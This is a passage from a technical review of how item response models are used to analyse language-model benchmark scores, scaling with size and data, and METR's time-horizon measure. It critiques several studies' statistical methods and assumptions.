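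Using averages has a drawback, because a benchmark's average doesn't follow the same curve as its items. Take the earlier example in which ability rises by 1 logit per tenfold increase in size, and suppose the benchmark has equal numbers of items with difficulties 0 and 3. Between 1 and 100 billion parameters, average accuracy rises from 14% to 43%, a gain of only 0.74 logits per tenfold increase. A logistic curve fitted to averages therefore mixes growth in ability with the spread of item difficulties. One version of Sloth estimates the shape of each benchmark's curve from the data, which can absorb some of the distortion, but Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the skills using the fixed logistic curve.

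To test the method, they held out all but the smallest model in one family at a time and predicted the benchmark scores of the held-out models. Sloth's average errors were similar to or lower than those of a version with a separate ability for every benchmark, so sharing a few skills across benchmarks lost little accuracy. For some benchmarks, even a version with one intercept for all families did well. Sloth also predicted the coding performance of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with "decent accuracy", using skills forecast without data from that model. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one base model and its instruction-tuned version.

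Good predictions don't show what the skills are, because many different mixtures of the same skills predict exactly the same scores. Maia Polo and colleagues choose the mixture in which each benchmark depends on as few skills as possible. When they fit three skills, they name them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. With two skills, instruction following merges with other abilities, and with four it again has no clear interpretation. The slope for instruction following is therefore harder to trust than the forecasts.

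### Treating families as random draws

Cai and colleagues keep Sloth's equation for the skills, but assume that the family intercepts come from a normal distribution. They also fix the meaning of each skill in advance with an anchor, a benchmark that depends on that skill alone. The four anchors are MATH for mathematics, IFEval for instruction following, HellaSwag for common sense and BBH for logical and linguistic reasoning. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The anchors remove the freedom to mix skills, but they require assuming that, for example, MATH measures only mathematical skill.

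Scores follow a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the variance is μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ), where φ is a precision that differs between benchmarks. With φ = 99, a language model with an expected score of 50% has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The framework can therefore predict a range of scores for an untested language model, while Sloth predicts only a single score.

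The data cover 285 language models, 170 families and 12 benchmarks from both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. To test predictions, Cai and colleagues withheld larger models from families such as Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Yi 1.5 and kept smaller ones. Nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the withheld models' actual scores. The intervals for GPQA and MuSR were wide, and scores on those two benchmarks did not rise consistently with model size. Most of the width came from scatter in the scores rather than uncertainty about the slopes, so more families would narrow the intervals only slightly.

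The next table converts the published slopes from one-unit increases in the natural logarithm to tenfold increases, with standard errors in brackets. The slopes apply at 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, where the published compute allocations imply that both logarithms are zero.

| Skill | Tenfold increase in size | Tenfold increase in tokens | Size slope ÷ token slope |
|---|---|---|---|
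| Mathematics | 0.99 (0.12) | 1.78 (0.20) | 0.56 |
| Instruction following | 0.44 (0.13) | 0.75 (0.20) | 0.59 |
| Common sense | 1.93 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.17) | 2.2 |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | 1.51 (0.25) | 1.02 (0.35) | 1.5 |

The slopes of different skills can't be compared directly, because each skill has its own unit, the standard deviation of its family intercepts. So a size slope twice as large for common sense as for mathematics doesn't mean that common sense grows twice as fast. The unit cancels in the last column, so those values can be compared across skills. Ten times the data improves mathematics nearly twice as much as ten times the size does, but improves common sense less than half as much. For logical reasoning, the two slopes are too uncertain to distinguish.

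Cai and colleagues describe instruction following as only weakly related to size and data, but the interaction between the two is positive and about 4.5 standard errors from zero. At 10 trillion tokens, the gain from a tenfold increase in model size is 1.25 instead of 0.44. At 0.15 trillion, it is slightly negative. Their description is therefore fair near 1 trillion tokens but understates the effect of size for language models trained on far more.

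The main theoretical result is a proof of consistency, meaning that the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, if the equations are right. The proof doesn't cover causes of ability that the equations leave out, and it requires the families to be independent. Cai and colleagues count Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version as two families. They also list calme-2.1-qwen2, calme-2.2-qwen2 and calme-2.3-qwen2 separately, although the names all suggest the same base model. The data therefore amount to fewer than 170 independent families, and the standard errors above are probably too small.

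The equation for ability also has no remainder ε for individual language models. Two models from the same family that have the same size and data must therefore have identical skills, and any difference in their scores counts as noise that is unrelated across benchmarks. Because families average only 1.7 members, the family intercept captures most of the variation that ε captures in mixed latent regression.

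### Is the general factor only a proxy for size?

Several researchers have found one dominant factor in language models' scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), for example, found a factor that accounted for 66% of the variance on an earlier version of the leaderboard and named it "artificial general ability". Kearns argues that such factors are mostly proxies for model size, and that the response model should include size so that the remaining capabilities become visible.

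Kearns tests this using the average scores of 4,395 leaderboard entries on 19 BBH subtasks, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The analysis fits five factors to the scores in four ways, with or without log size as a predictor, and with the scores as raw percentages or as logits corrected for guessing.

With raw percentages and no model size, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. Switching to logits was enough to break up this dominant factor, and the three largest factors then explained 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size as well made hardly any difference (41%, 36% and 14%).

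Kearns also reports that adding size improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. With logits, it fell by about 3,300, a large improvement. This is good evidence for the undisputed claim that size helps to predict scores, but it doesn't show that a general ability is absent once the analyst accounts for size. The absolute fit became slightly worse, with the comparative fit index falling from 0.984 to 0.978. This may be because size also affects some subtasks directly, which this response model rules out.

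In a simpler part of the analysis, Kearns removed the trend with size from each subtask, and the average correlation between two subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explained only 47% of the variance in the original dominant factor. So size accounts for a substantial part of what the subtasks share, but more than half of the dominant factor's variance reflects something else, perhaps better training data or large groups of near-copies. The analysis can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include a family or contributor effect.

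Mixed latent regression doesn't force a choice between ability and size, because it keeps the general factor and estimates its slope on size.

In the prediction test, Kearns estimated capabilities from 18 subtasks, used the lowest 80% of scores on the nineteenth to learn how it depended on those capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. On the logit scale, the average squared error was 1.16 for structured capabilities and 1.47 for principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues, both clearly better than the 3.56 for size alone.

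The difference between the two sets is much less certain. Structured capabilities had lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and one subtask, working out when someone could have visited a place, produced about 70% of the gap in average error. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.64, but that test doesn't account for both methods predicting the same subtasks. Comparing them subtask by subtask gives a gap of about 1.4 standard errors, which is still inconclusive.

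The capabilities emerge at different model sizes, so a single slope for BBH may not be very informative. One covers simple counting and parsing and rises early with size. Another covers sarcasm and everyday causal judgements and begins later. A third involves keeping track of several changes in sequence and appears mostly in the largest language models. These descriptions are interpretations of an exploratory analysis, but they are consistent with the suspicion that BBH's flat specific slope in the leaderboard regression combines several skills.

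### Item difficulties across training runs

Truong and colleagues take their pre-training data from DataDecide instead of the leaderboard. DataDecide is a controlled experiment in which researchers trained language models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 data mixtures. They tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested many of the models at several points during training.

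The procedure has four steps:

1. Five data mixtures serve to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item, using the probability that each language model gives the correct option.
2. For the other 20 mixtures, 50 questions per benchmark provide an estimate of each language model's ability. That makes 500 questions in all, or 1.3% of the total.
3. For each mixture and benchmark, a straight line relates ability to the logarithm of training computation.
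4. The line gives the ability of a larger language model, and the item parameters convert that ability into a predicted score.

Scale is used only in the third step, after the abilities are known, so this is a two-step method and not a latent regression. Its slope also can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of data.

The test was to use only smaller models to predict which data mixture would give the better 1-billion-parameter language model. On MMLU and both parts of ARC, a set of school science questions, the method matched the best conventional one. It did better on four benchmarks of common sense and everyday knowledge. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no useful trend.

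Truong and colleagues attribute these failures to items that are too alike. On BoolQ the standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19, compared with 0.55 on the harder part of ARC. But similar difficulties alone should not cause such failures. An item's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when its difficulty matches the language model's ability, so a test of well-matched items can be very informative. Low discriminations are a more likely cause, since halving an item's discrimination a cuts its information to a quarter.

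Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into easy and hard items, estimated ability from the easy ones, and predicted the scaling curve for the hard ones with low error. Abilities estimated from the easy part of ARC also predicted the curve for the hard part, and abilities estimated from the two parts correlated at 0.99. These results support the method's central idea of separating ability from item difficulty, at least within one subject.

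The abilities measured by most of the ten benchmarks were also highly correlated. This is weaker evidence for one general ability, because the largest language models were 250 times the size of the smallest, and abilities that all grow with size can be correlated for that reason alone.

Truong and colleagues extend the method to repeated sampling, where a language model tries the same question k times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

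1 − (1 − p)^k

If a language model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, compared with only 10% if the chance per attempt is 0.1%. More attempts raise the chance of at least one success even though the model's ability stays the same. Using 12 language models and 120 questions, Truong and colleagues found that item response estimates from 50 attempts per question predicted how this chance grows over up to 2,500 attempts better than raw success rates did in nearly all cases.

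They first removed questions with extremely low success rates. Such questions largely determine how a benchmark's success rate grows over many attempts, so the results may not hold for benchmarks that include them.

### Opposite advice from one leaderboard

Researchers can use both Sloth and the random-family framework to help decide how to divide a fixed training budget between model size and data. The table shows the recommended splits for similar budgets, about 5.8 × 10²¹ operations for Sloth and 4.0 × 10²¹ for the random-family framework.

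| Skill | Method | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, including MATH and BBH | Sloth | 5.4 billion | 0.18 trillion |
| Mathematics | random-family | 0.07 billion | 9.5 trillion |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | random-family | 4.5 billion | 0.15 trillion |
| Knowledge | Sloth | 0.16 billion | 6.0 trillion |
| Common sense | random-family | 4.5 billion | 0.15 trillion |
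| Instruction following | Sloth | 0.30 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Instruction following | random-family | 0.53 billion | 1.3 trillion |

Developers should not follow most of this advice literally. For mathematical skill, the recommended choice is a model with 70 million parameters trained on 9.5 trillion tokens. This extreme answer comes from the equation. Under a fixed budget, raising log size by one unit lowers log tokens by one unit, which changes the skill by β₁ − β₂. If the interaction is negligible, that difference is the same everywhere, so the "best" choice is always at the edge of the permitted range. The classic formula for training loss avoids this because it has diminishing returns to both size and data. Apart from instruction following, the table is therefore best read as showing which of the two slopes is larger.

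Even on that reading, the methods conflict, though for reasoning this is partly because they define it differently. Sloth's reasoning skill combines mathematics with the logic puzzles of BBH, while Cai and colleagues separate the two and find that they differ. Their result for BBH agrees with Sloth's for reasoning.

Different definitions of the skills can't explain the conflict over knowledge and common sense, because both analyses group almost the same benchmarks. Sloth's knowledge skill depends mainly on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. In the random-family framework, ARC and WinoGrande also align with the skill that HellaSwag defines. Yet one analysis links this group more strongly to data and the other to model size.

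The two analyses may disagree because they treat families differently. Developers often train every size in a family on the same number of tokens. Within such a family, α_f and β₂ log t are both constants, and no analysis can separate them. Because Sloth gives every family a free intercept, its token slope depends heavily on the few families in which the amount of data varies. The random-family framework also uses differences between families, but newer families tend to have both more data and better methods. Its token slope for mathematics could therefore include the effect of years of progress in selecting mathematical training data. The two analyses also used different numbers of families and skills. Fitting both methods to the same language models with the same number of skills would show which of these differences matters.

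All five people who wrote Sloth also worked on the random-family framework, which extends Sloth's dataset. The structured capabilities model and the regression by Hardy and colleagues use data from nearly the same snapshot of the leaderboard's second version. When these studies agree, they provide much less support than independent studies would, because a flaw in the leaderboard's items or format would affect them all. The conflict over common sense shows that the leaderboard's data can support opposite conclusions under different assumptions.

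### What counts as knowledge or reasoning?

The studies also attach the same words to different benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Hardy and colleagues' regression | Sloth | Random-family framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | mainly knowledge | reasoning | aligned with BBH |
| GPQA | complex reasoning | reasoning | aligned with BBH |
| BBH | complex reasoning | reasoning | logical and linguistic reasoning |
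| HellaSwag | not in the data | knowledge | common-sense reasoning |
| IFEval | instruction following | instruction following | instruction following |

Hardy and colleagues base their claim that knowledge grows with size mainly on the specific slope for MMLU-Pro. Sloth assigns the same benchmark to reasoning and finds that reasoning depends mainly on size. Both studies find that larger language models do better on MMLU-Pro, though they seem to disagree about whether size helps knowledge or reasoning.

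Sloth and the random-family framework have no general factor, so their slopes include the growth that all skills share, which the leaderboard regression's specific slopes exclude. BBH's specific slope of −0.05 in that regression is therefore compatible with the random-family framework's slope of 1.51 for the skill that BBH defines.

The studies agree most closely on instruction following. In Sloth, instruction tuning changes this skill far more than size or data do. In the random-family framework, the chat versions of the Yi-1.5 language models are clearly better at it than the originals but differ little on the other three skills. In Hardy and colleagues' regression, using a chat template had a much larger effect on the IFEval factor than size did. All three results fit the usual explanation that developers teach this skill mostly after pretraining.

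It is much less clear whether such tuning harms reasoning. Maia Polo and colleagues describe its effect on reasoning as moderate and negative in one place, but say in another that it follows no clear rule. Cai and colleagues suggest it may help mathematics slightly. These mixed results give little support to a general "alignment tax" on reasoning.

### Evidence from controlled training

Controlled experiments can separate size from data because the researchers choose both. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that knowledge questions favour more parameters, while reasoning, measured with coding tasks, favours more training tokens. The difference remained when the researchers varied the mixture of training data.

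Cai and colleagues say their results align with those of Roberts and colleagues. This is reasonable for mathematics, which, like code, requires exact, multi-step work and favoured tokens. But Cai and colleagues group HellaSwag and BBH with the knowledge-oriented question-answering benchmarks that favour parameters, while elsewhere in the paper these two benchmarks represent common-sense reasoning and logical reasoning. By those labels, two of the framework's three reasoning skills lean towards parameters, whereas Roberts and colleagues found that code favours tokens.

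Sloth's reasoning skill depends more on model size and its knowledge skill depends more on data, both the reverse of the experimental result. But Sloth's "knowledge" may be a different skill from the one in the experiments, because completing an everyday scene or resolving a pronoun is a poor test of how many facts a language model can store.

The experiments deserve more weight on the narrow question of how to divide a budget between size and data, because differences between developers can't distort their results. They support the idea that storing facts takes parameters, which is also the simplest explanation of the MMLU-Pro slope. Their evidence about reasoning covers code, and neither they nor the leaderboard studies show that reasoning in general gains less from size than knowledge does.

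## Can item difficulty be explained, and do hard items scale differently?

Most of the studies so far estimate an item's difficulty from the answers alone. This places the item on the ability scale but doesn't explain why it falls there. An analyst can instead relate difficulty to something measured separately from the answers. In the best-known example, the research non-profit METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

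### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. They then fitted a curve to the results of each AI agent, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it run commands:

P(success) = σ(aₚ(log hₚ − log tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the time a human takes to complete task i, and hₚ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The slope aₚ describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of leading agents had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

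In item response terms, log h is ability and log t is difficulty. Kwa and colleagues point out that they depart from the two-parameter model by fixing the difficulties in advance and by estimating a discrimination for each agent instead of each item. Fixing the difficulties lets them fit each agent separately and report its ability as a number of minutes.

In return, the equation requires all tasks of the same length to be equally hard for AI, because it is a linear logistic test model with task length as its only feature and no item residual. Results from METR contradict this requirement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for a GPT-5 agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50%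 chance of success on every task, six attempts would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, measured this variation by adding a residual to each task's difficulty. One standard deviation of the residual was equivalent to multiplying the task's length by 4.7. A 10-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is therefore as hard for AI as a typical 47-minute task.

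The equation also treats the human times as exact. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Where no usable timing exists, METR relies on a researcher's estimate, and 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 4. The times also depend on who does the task. On four issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the contractors' times matched AI performance better. A time horizon therefore compares an agent with a skilled newcomer to a project. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa also corrects the misreading that a time horizon is how long an agent can work on its own.

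### Letting difficulty depart from human time

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 26 language models and 228 tasks from 79 families of similar tasks, and compared four response models.

| Response model | Slope | How difficulty depends on log human time | Residual difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original | one per language model | straight line | none |
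| Baseline | one for all | straight line | none |
| Model 1 | one for all | rising curve | none |
| Model 2 | one for all | rising curve | for each task and task family |

Model 2 is an explanatory item response model. In the notation used here, it is

logit(P) = a(θₚ − bᵢ)

bᵢ = f(log tᵢ) + g_F + uᵢ

The function f is smooth and never decreases. All tasks in family F share the random effect g_F, while uᵢ is specific to a single task, and the spread of both can change with task length. Each language model has a fixed ability and the items are random draws, which is the reverse of a latent regression. The equations don't include model size or release date.

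Model 2 also accounts for repeated attempts at the same task. If the attempts were independent, the baseline would predict that a language model's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. Nguyen and Fithian therefore let attempts at the same task correlate, so that extra attempts add less information. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, six attempts would be worth 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent ones.

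They fitted Model 2 by maximum likelihood, using expectation-maximisation with quadrature over the task difficulties. To find a horizon, they averaged the chance of success over the possible difficulties of tasks of a given length, then found the length at which this average was 50%.

This averaging has little effect on the 50% horizon but a large effect on the 80% horizon, because unusually hard tasks lower the average by more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss found an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length and 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Kwa and his METR colleague Alexander Barry replied that METR's curve already reflects the variation between tasks, since it is fitted to all the tasks at each length. Moss accepted that the curve does not describe typical tasks. Barry's own Bayesian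 analysis gave recent language models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because they included the noise in researchers' time estimates.

The re-analysis mainly found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but follows a nearly straight line outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is that human time measures the wrong thing on short tasks. METR staff watched recordings of people at work and found that, on many tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time.

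Nguyen and Fithian tested predictions on task families left out of the fit. Models 1 and 2 both beat the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement came mostly from language models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest language models, the curves nearly coincide. For most individual language models, the difference in accuracy was too uncertain to tell apart from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling them.

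The new horizons are point estimates and are still subject to the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of tasks. When METR resamples task families, tasks and attempts, its intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) notes that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that determined the leading horizons that year. METR adds that correcting for noise in human times might lower the longest horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

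The abilities are less sensitive to these choices. After a linear rescaling, the abilities from Model 2 matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996. Some of this agreement is expected, because in response models with a shared slope, ability depends mainly on how many tasks a language model completes. Still, METR's chart seems to be a good record of ability, even where its conversion into minutes is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

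### From the answers back to human time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, work in the opposite direction. They estimate difficulty from the answers of language models and use it to predict how long people would take, which could spare evaluators the cost of timing people on every new benchmark. The method has three steps:

1. A two-parameter model, fitted by Bayesian sampling to several benchmarks at once, gives every task a difficulty and a discrimination.
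2. On METR's tasks, where human times exist, a straight line relates the logarithm of human time to difficulty.
3. The line converts the difficulties of tasks in other benchmarks into human times.

On METR's tasks, the line had an R² of 0.81, and each unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26. Liu and colleagues tested the conversion on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that annotators had sorted into four time ranges. BRIDGE placed tasks in the right range more often than a formula based on raw success rates did, and more often than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did when estimating the times from the task descriptions. On Cybench's cybersecurity challenges, 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time.

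The Cybench result is less impressive than it sounds. Liu and colleagues dropped the challenges that no language model solved, because difficulty cannot be estimated from failures alone, but predictions would be most useful for those challenges. R² was only 0.45 on the rest. If most errors are below a factor of two and R² is still so low, the times for the remaining challenges probably cover a fairly narrow range.

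The flat region also limits the conversion from difficulty to time, because if 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for language models, we cannot tell from a new task's difficulty which length it is. For long tasks, the result depends on which variable is predicted from the other. Liu and colleagues predict time from difficulty, and each unit of difficulty multiplies time by 2.26. If they had predicted difficulty from time and inverted the line, the multiplier would have been about 2.7, because the two slopes differ by a factor equal to R². Over four units, human time would then increase 56-fold instead of 26-fold.

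BRIDGE gives a doubling time of about 6 months for the 50% horizon, close to METR's figure. Its time scale comes from METR's tasks and human timings, so the validation is less independent than Liu and colleagues describe. The agreement still shows that the trend holds when difficulty is estimated from models' answers and other benchmarks are added to the data.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

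A developer might also want to predict an item's difficulty before any language model has attempted it. To do this, Cui and colleagues showed a language model groups of easy and hard questions and prompted it to explain the difference. They then used another language model to identify which questions fitted each proposed explanation, and a regression to select the explanations that best accounted for difficulty.

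Of the 15 leading explanations across three benchmarks, 13 clearly separated harder questions from easier ones. BBH logic puzzles that require putting at least five things in order were 1.4 logits harder than the others. GSM8K questions with a faulty reference answer were 3.7 logits harder, though only 1% of the test questions had one.

The explanations predicted difficulty about as well as opaque methods that use a question's numerical representation. When Cui and colleagues edited questions to add or remove a feature, the measured difficulty changed in the expected direction. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, because an edit leaves the rest of the question mostly unchanged. The explanations were weakest on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a missing word refers to. None of the five leading explanations there had a large effect.

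Other methods also leave much of the variation unexplained. *JE-IRT* (2025) represents each question as a vector and uses the vector's length as its difficulty. That length alone distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. Part of the remaining variation depends on how well a question suits a particular language model, which a single difficulty value cannot capture. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), a study of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, similarly concludes from its review of earlier work that text carries real but incomplete information about difficulty for human test-takers. An item-explanatory model of a benchmark therefore still needs the residual uᵢ.

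### Are the same items hard for people?

METR's data suggest that an item's difficulty for language models is related to human measures of its difficulty, but several studies find almost no relationship. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated Rasch difficulties from the answers of thousands of language models and compared them with school grade, expert ratings, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in the MATH benchmark. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH, and in MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were slightly easier.

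These measures are stand-ins for human difficulty, since none records how many people fail a question. How well human time predicts difficulty for AI also depends on how widely the times vary. Moss's residual has a standard deviation of 0.67 on a base-10 logarithmic scale of time. If log times had a standard deviation of 1.2, as they might in a collection that runs from seconds to days, human time would explain 76% of the variance in difficulty for AI. It would explain only 17% if the standard deviation were 0.3, as in a benchmark where most items take people between half and twice the usual time. The relationship can therefore look strong across METR's tasks but weak within a school test.

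*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) examines a different kind of task, grading children's short written answers. In 890 results from earlier studies, how hard a question was for human experts to grade had no detectable effect on how well language models graded it, and some of the easiest questions for people to grade were the hardest for language models. But the results cover only ten questions. With ten points, even a simple correlation must exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could go undetected.

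Human time also predicts AI success poorly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR, which found that the two correlate only weakly on video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time has little predictive power across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that as problems get harder, the effort AI needs grows faster than human effort, because people are better at ruling out unpromising approaches. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) tested this on 50 computational mathematics problems. It compared the five fastest human times for each problem with the number of tokens a language model generated per correct answer, including tokens from failed attempts. For 20 of 25 configurations, token use grew less than proportionally with human time. For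 GPT-5.4, a problem that took people ten times as long required about 4.4 times as many tokens.

The result applies only to problems that a language model usually solves, because Holmes and Schmitt excluded problems with a success rate below 50%. Lowering the threshold to 25% raised GPT-5.4's factor from 4.4 to 5.6. This still counts against Gowers's prediction, but the test excludes problems that a language model almost never solves, where its search might break down.

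### Does the scaling slope depend on difficulty?

In a Rasch model the answer is no in logits, although accuracy rises fastest on items close to the language model's ability. To test this, the analyst can let the effect of difficulty change with size:

logit(P) = θₚ − (1 − γxₚ)bᵢ

If γ is zero, this is the Rasch model. If γ is 0.2 and the scaling slope is 1, an item with b = 3 gains 1.6 logits for each tenfold increase in size, and one with b = −3 gains only 0.4. The gap in difficulty between the two items therefore shrinks as language models grow. If an outside measure of difficulty is available, such as log human time, an analyst can use it as the item feature q in the interaction described earlier, which gives a slope of β + γqᵢ.

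METR's original equation already contains an unrestricted version of this interaction, because every agent has its own slope aₚ. If hard tasks gained more than easy ones, the slope would become shallower as agents improved. METR tested whether separate slopes help by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. A single slope for all agents predicted best on both measures of error, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures. Truong and colleagues also successfully predicted the scaling curves of hard items from easy ones, so there is probably no large interaction in these data. A small one could still exist, because noise in the separate slopes can make their predictions worse even if the true slopes differ. METR also compared agents of different ability, not different sizes of one language model.

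Separate slopes can also distort the horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, although the altered record was strictly better. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved its 50% point towards longer tasks.

Guessing can create a false interaction between model size and item difficulty. An analyst who ignores guessing underestimates gains most where a language model is mostly guessing, as in the earlier four-option example. Performance on hard multiple-choice items would then seem to improve slowly with size among small language models, even if guessing were the only departure from the Rasch model.

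### Sorting items by the answers under study

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported a stronger dependence on difficulty in 56 language models, using six sets of questions where accuracy stays flat and then jumps. As training computation increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The two trends cancelled each other at first, which would explain the flat stretch before the jump.

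If the falls in performance are real, they would rule out a Rasch model with a positive slope. Wu and Lo suggest that language models go through a stage of answering a simpler question than the one asked. On one hard item, about where heat "doesn't" flow from, the smaller language models on average gave the correct option the lowest probability of the four, apparently because they missed the negation.

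But Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the average performance of the language models below the jump, then plotted the trends of those same models. This can create an apparent difference between easy and hard items when none exists. Suppose 25 small models each have a 40% chance of answering each item in a large benchmark correctly, and all the items are equally hard. Some items will get more correct answers than others by luck. An analyst sorts the items by their number of correct answers, then tests larger models, which have a 60% chance on every item.

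| Group of items | Small models | Larger models | Apparent gain | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hardest" tenth | 23% | 60% | 37 points | 1.6 |
| "Easiest" tenth | 57% | 60% | 3 points | 0.1 |
| All items | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 0.8 |

The true gain is 0.8 logits on every item. If the small language models share training data and so make the same mistakes, averaging removes less of the luck and the distortion grows. On the items that appear easiest, larger language models could even seem to do worse than the small ones.

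Sorting could also bend the curves. The smallest language models give all the options similar probabilities, so the groups start close together. Somewhat larger models clearly favor some options, often wrong ones, and sorting by those preferences drives the groups apart. Models above the cutoff were not used for sorting, so the groups converge again. The hard group's curve would then dip and the easy group's would bulge, much as Wu and Lo observed. The negation example suggests that some of their pattern is real, but their design cannot show how much.

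The remedy is to sort the items with one set of language models and measure the trends with another, preferably from different families. Kordi and colleagues did part of this by checking their difficulty estimates on Qwen3 language models, which they had not used to produce the estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of items to the hardest, so the order of difficulty also holds for new language models. This check did not test whether the trends differ in slope between groups.

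Fitting everything in one regression does not fully solve the problem. If an item's difficulty is its position at 1 billion parameters and most of the language models are larger, an error that makes the item look too hard at that size also makes its slope look too steep. Defining difficulty at the average model size in the data removes most of this link between the two errors. It is better still to model each item's difficulty and slope as drawn from a joint normal distribution and estimate their correlation within the response model, which allows for the errors in both.

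### Why larger language models still miss easy items

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, avoided the sorting problem by measuring how hard items are for people. They tested 32 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They measured difficulty with features such as the number of carried digits in a sum, and used a survey to convert these measures into the percentage of people expected to fail.

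In almost every case, success rates fell as items became harder for humans, but no difficulty level was easy enough to guarantee success. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% success on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

Failures on easy items are compatible with a Rasch model if items that are easy for people vary in difficulty for AI. Suppose a language model's ability is 3 logits above the average difficulty of such a group, and the items' difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits. Its chance is 95% on a typical item but only about 87% averaged over the group. The lack of improvement between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 is harder to reconcile with equal slopes. It could reflect a real interaction, or a share of failures that have nothing to do with ability, such as misread instructions.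 A response model can represent such failures with a ceiling:

P = c × σ(θ − b)

With c = 0.95, no language model can exceed 95% on any item, however able it is.

The language models in that study are now far behind the leading ones, and there is little later evidence on the point. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others, but these are selected examples and give no error rate. *The Hot Mess of AI*, presented at a 2026 conference, found that larger language models behaved less coherently than smaller ones in several settings. The effect of scale depended on the task, and the paper did not compare accuracy on easy and hard items. METR still saw occasional failures on very short tasks in 2026. Its predictions were about as accurate with a 99.5% ceiling on its curve as without one, so it is unclear from its data whether those failures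 need a separate explanation.
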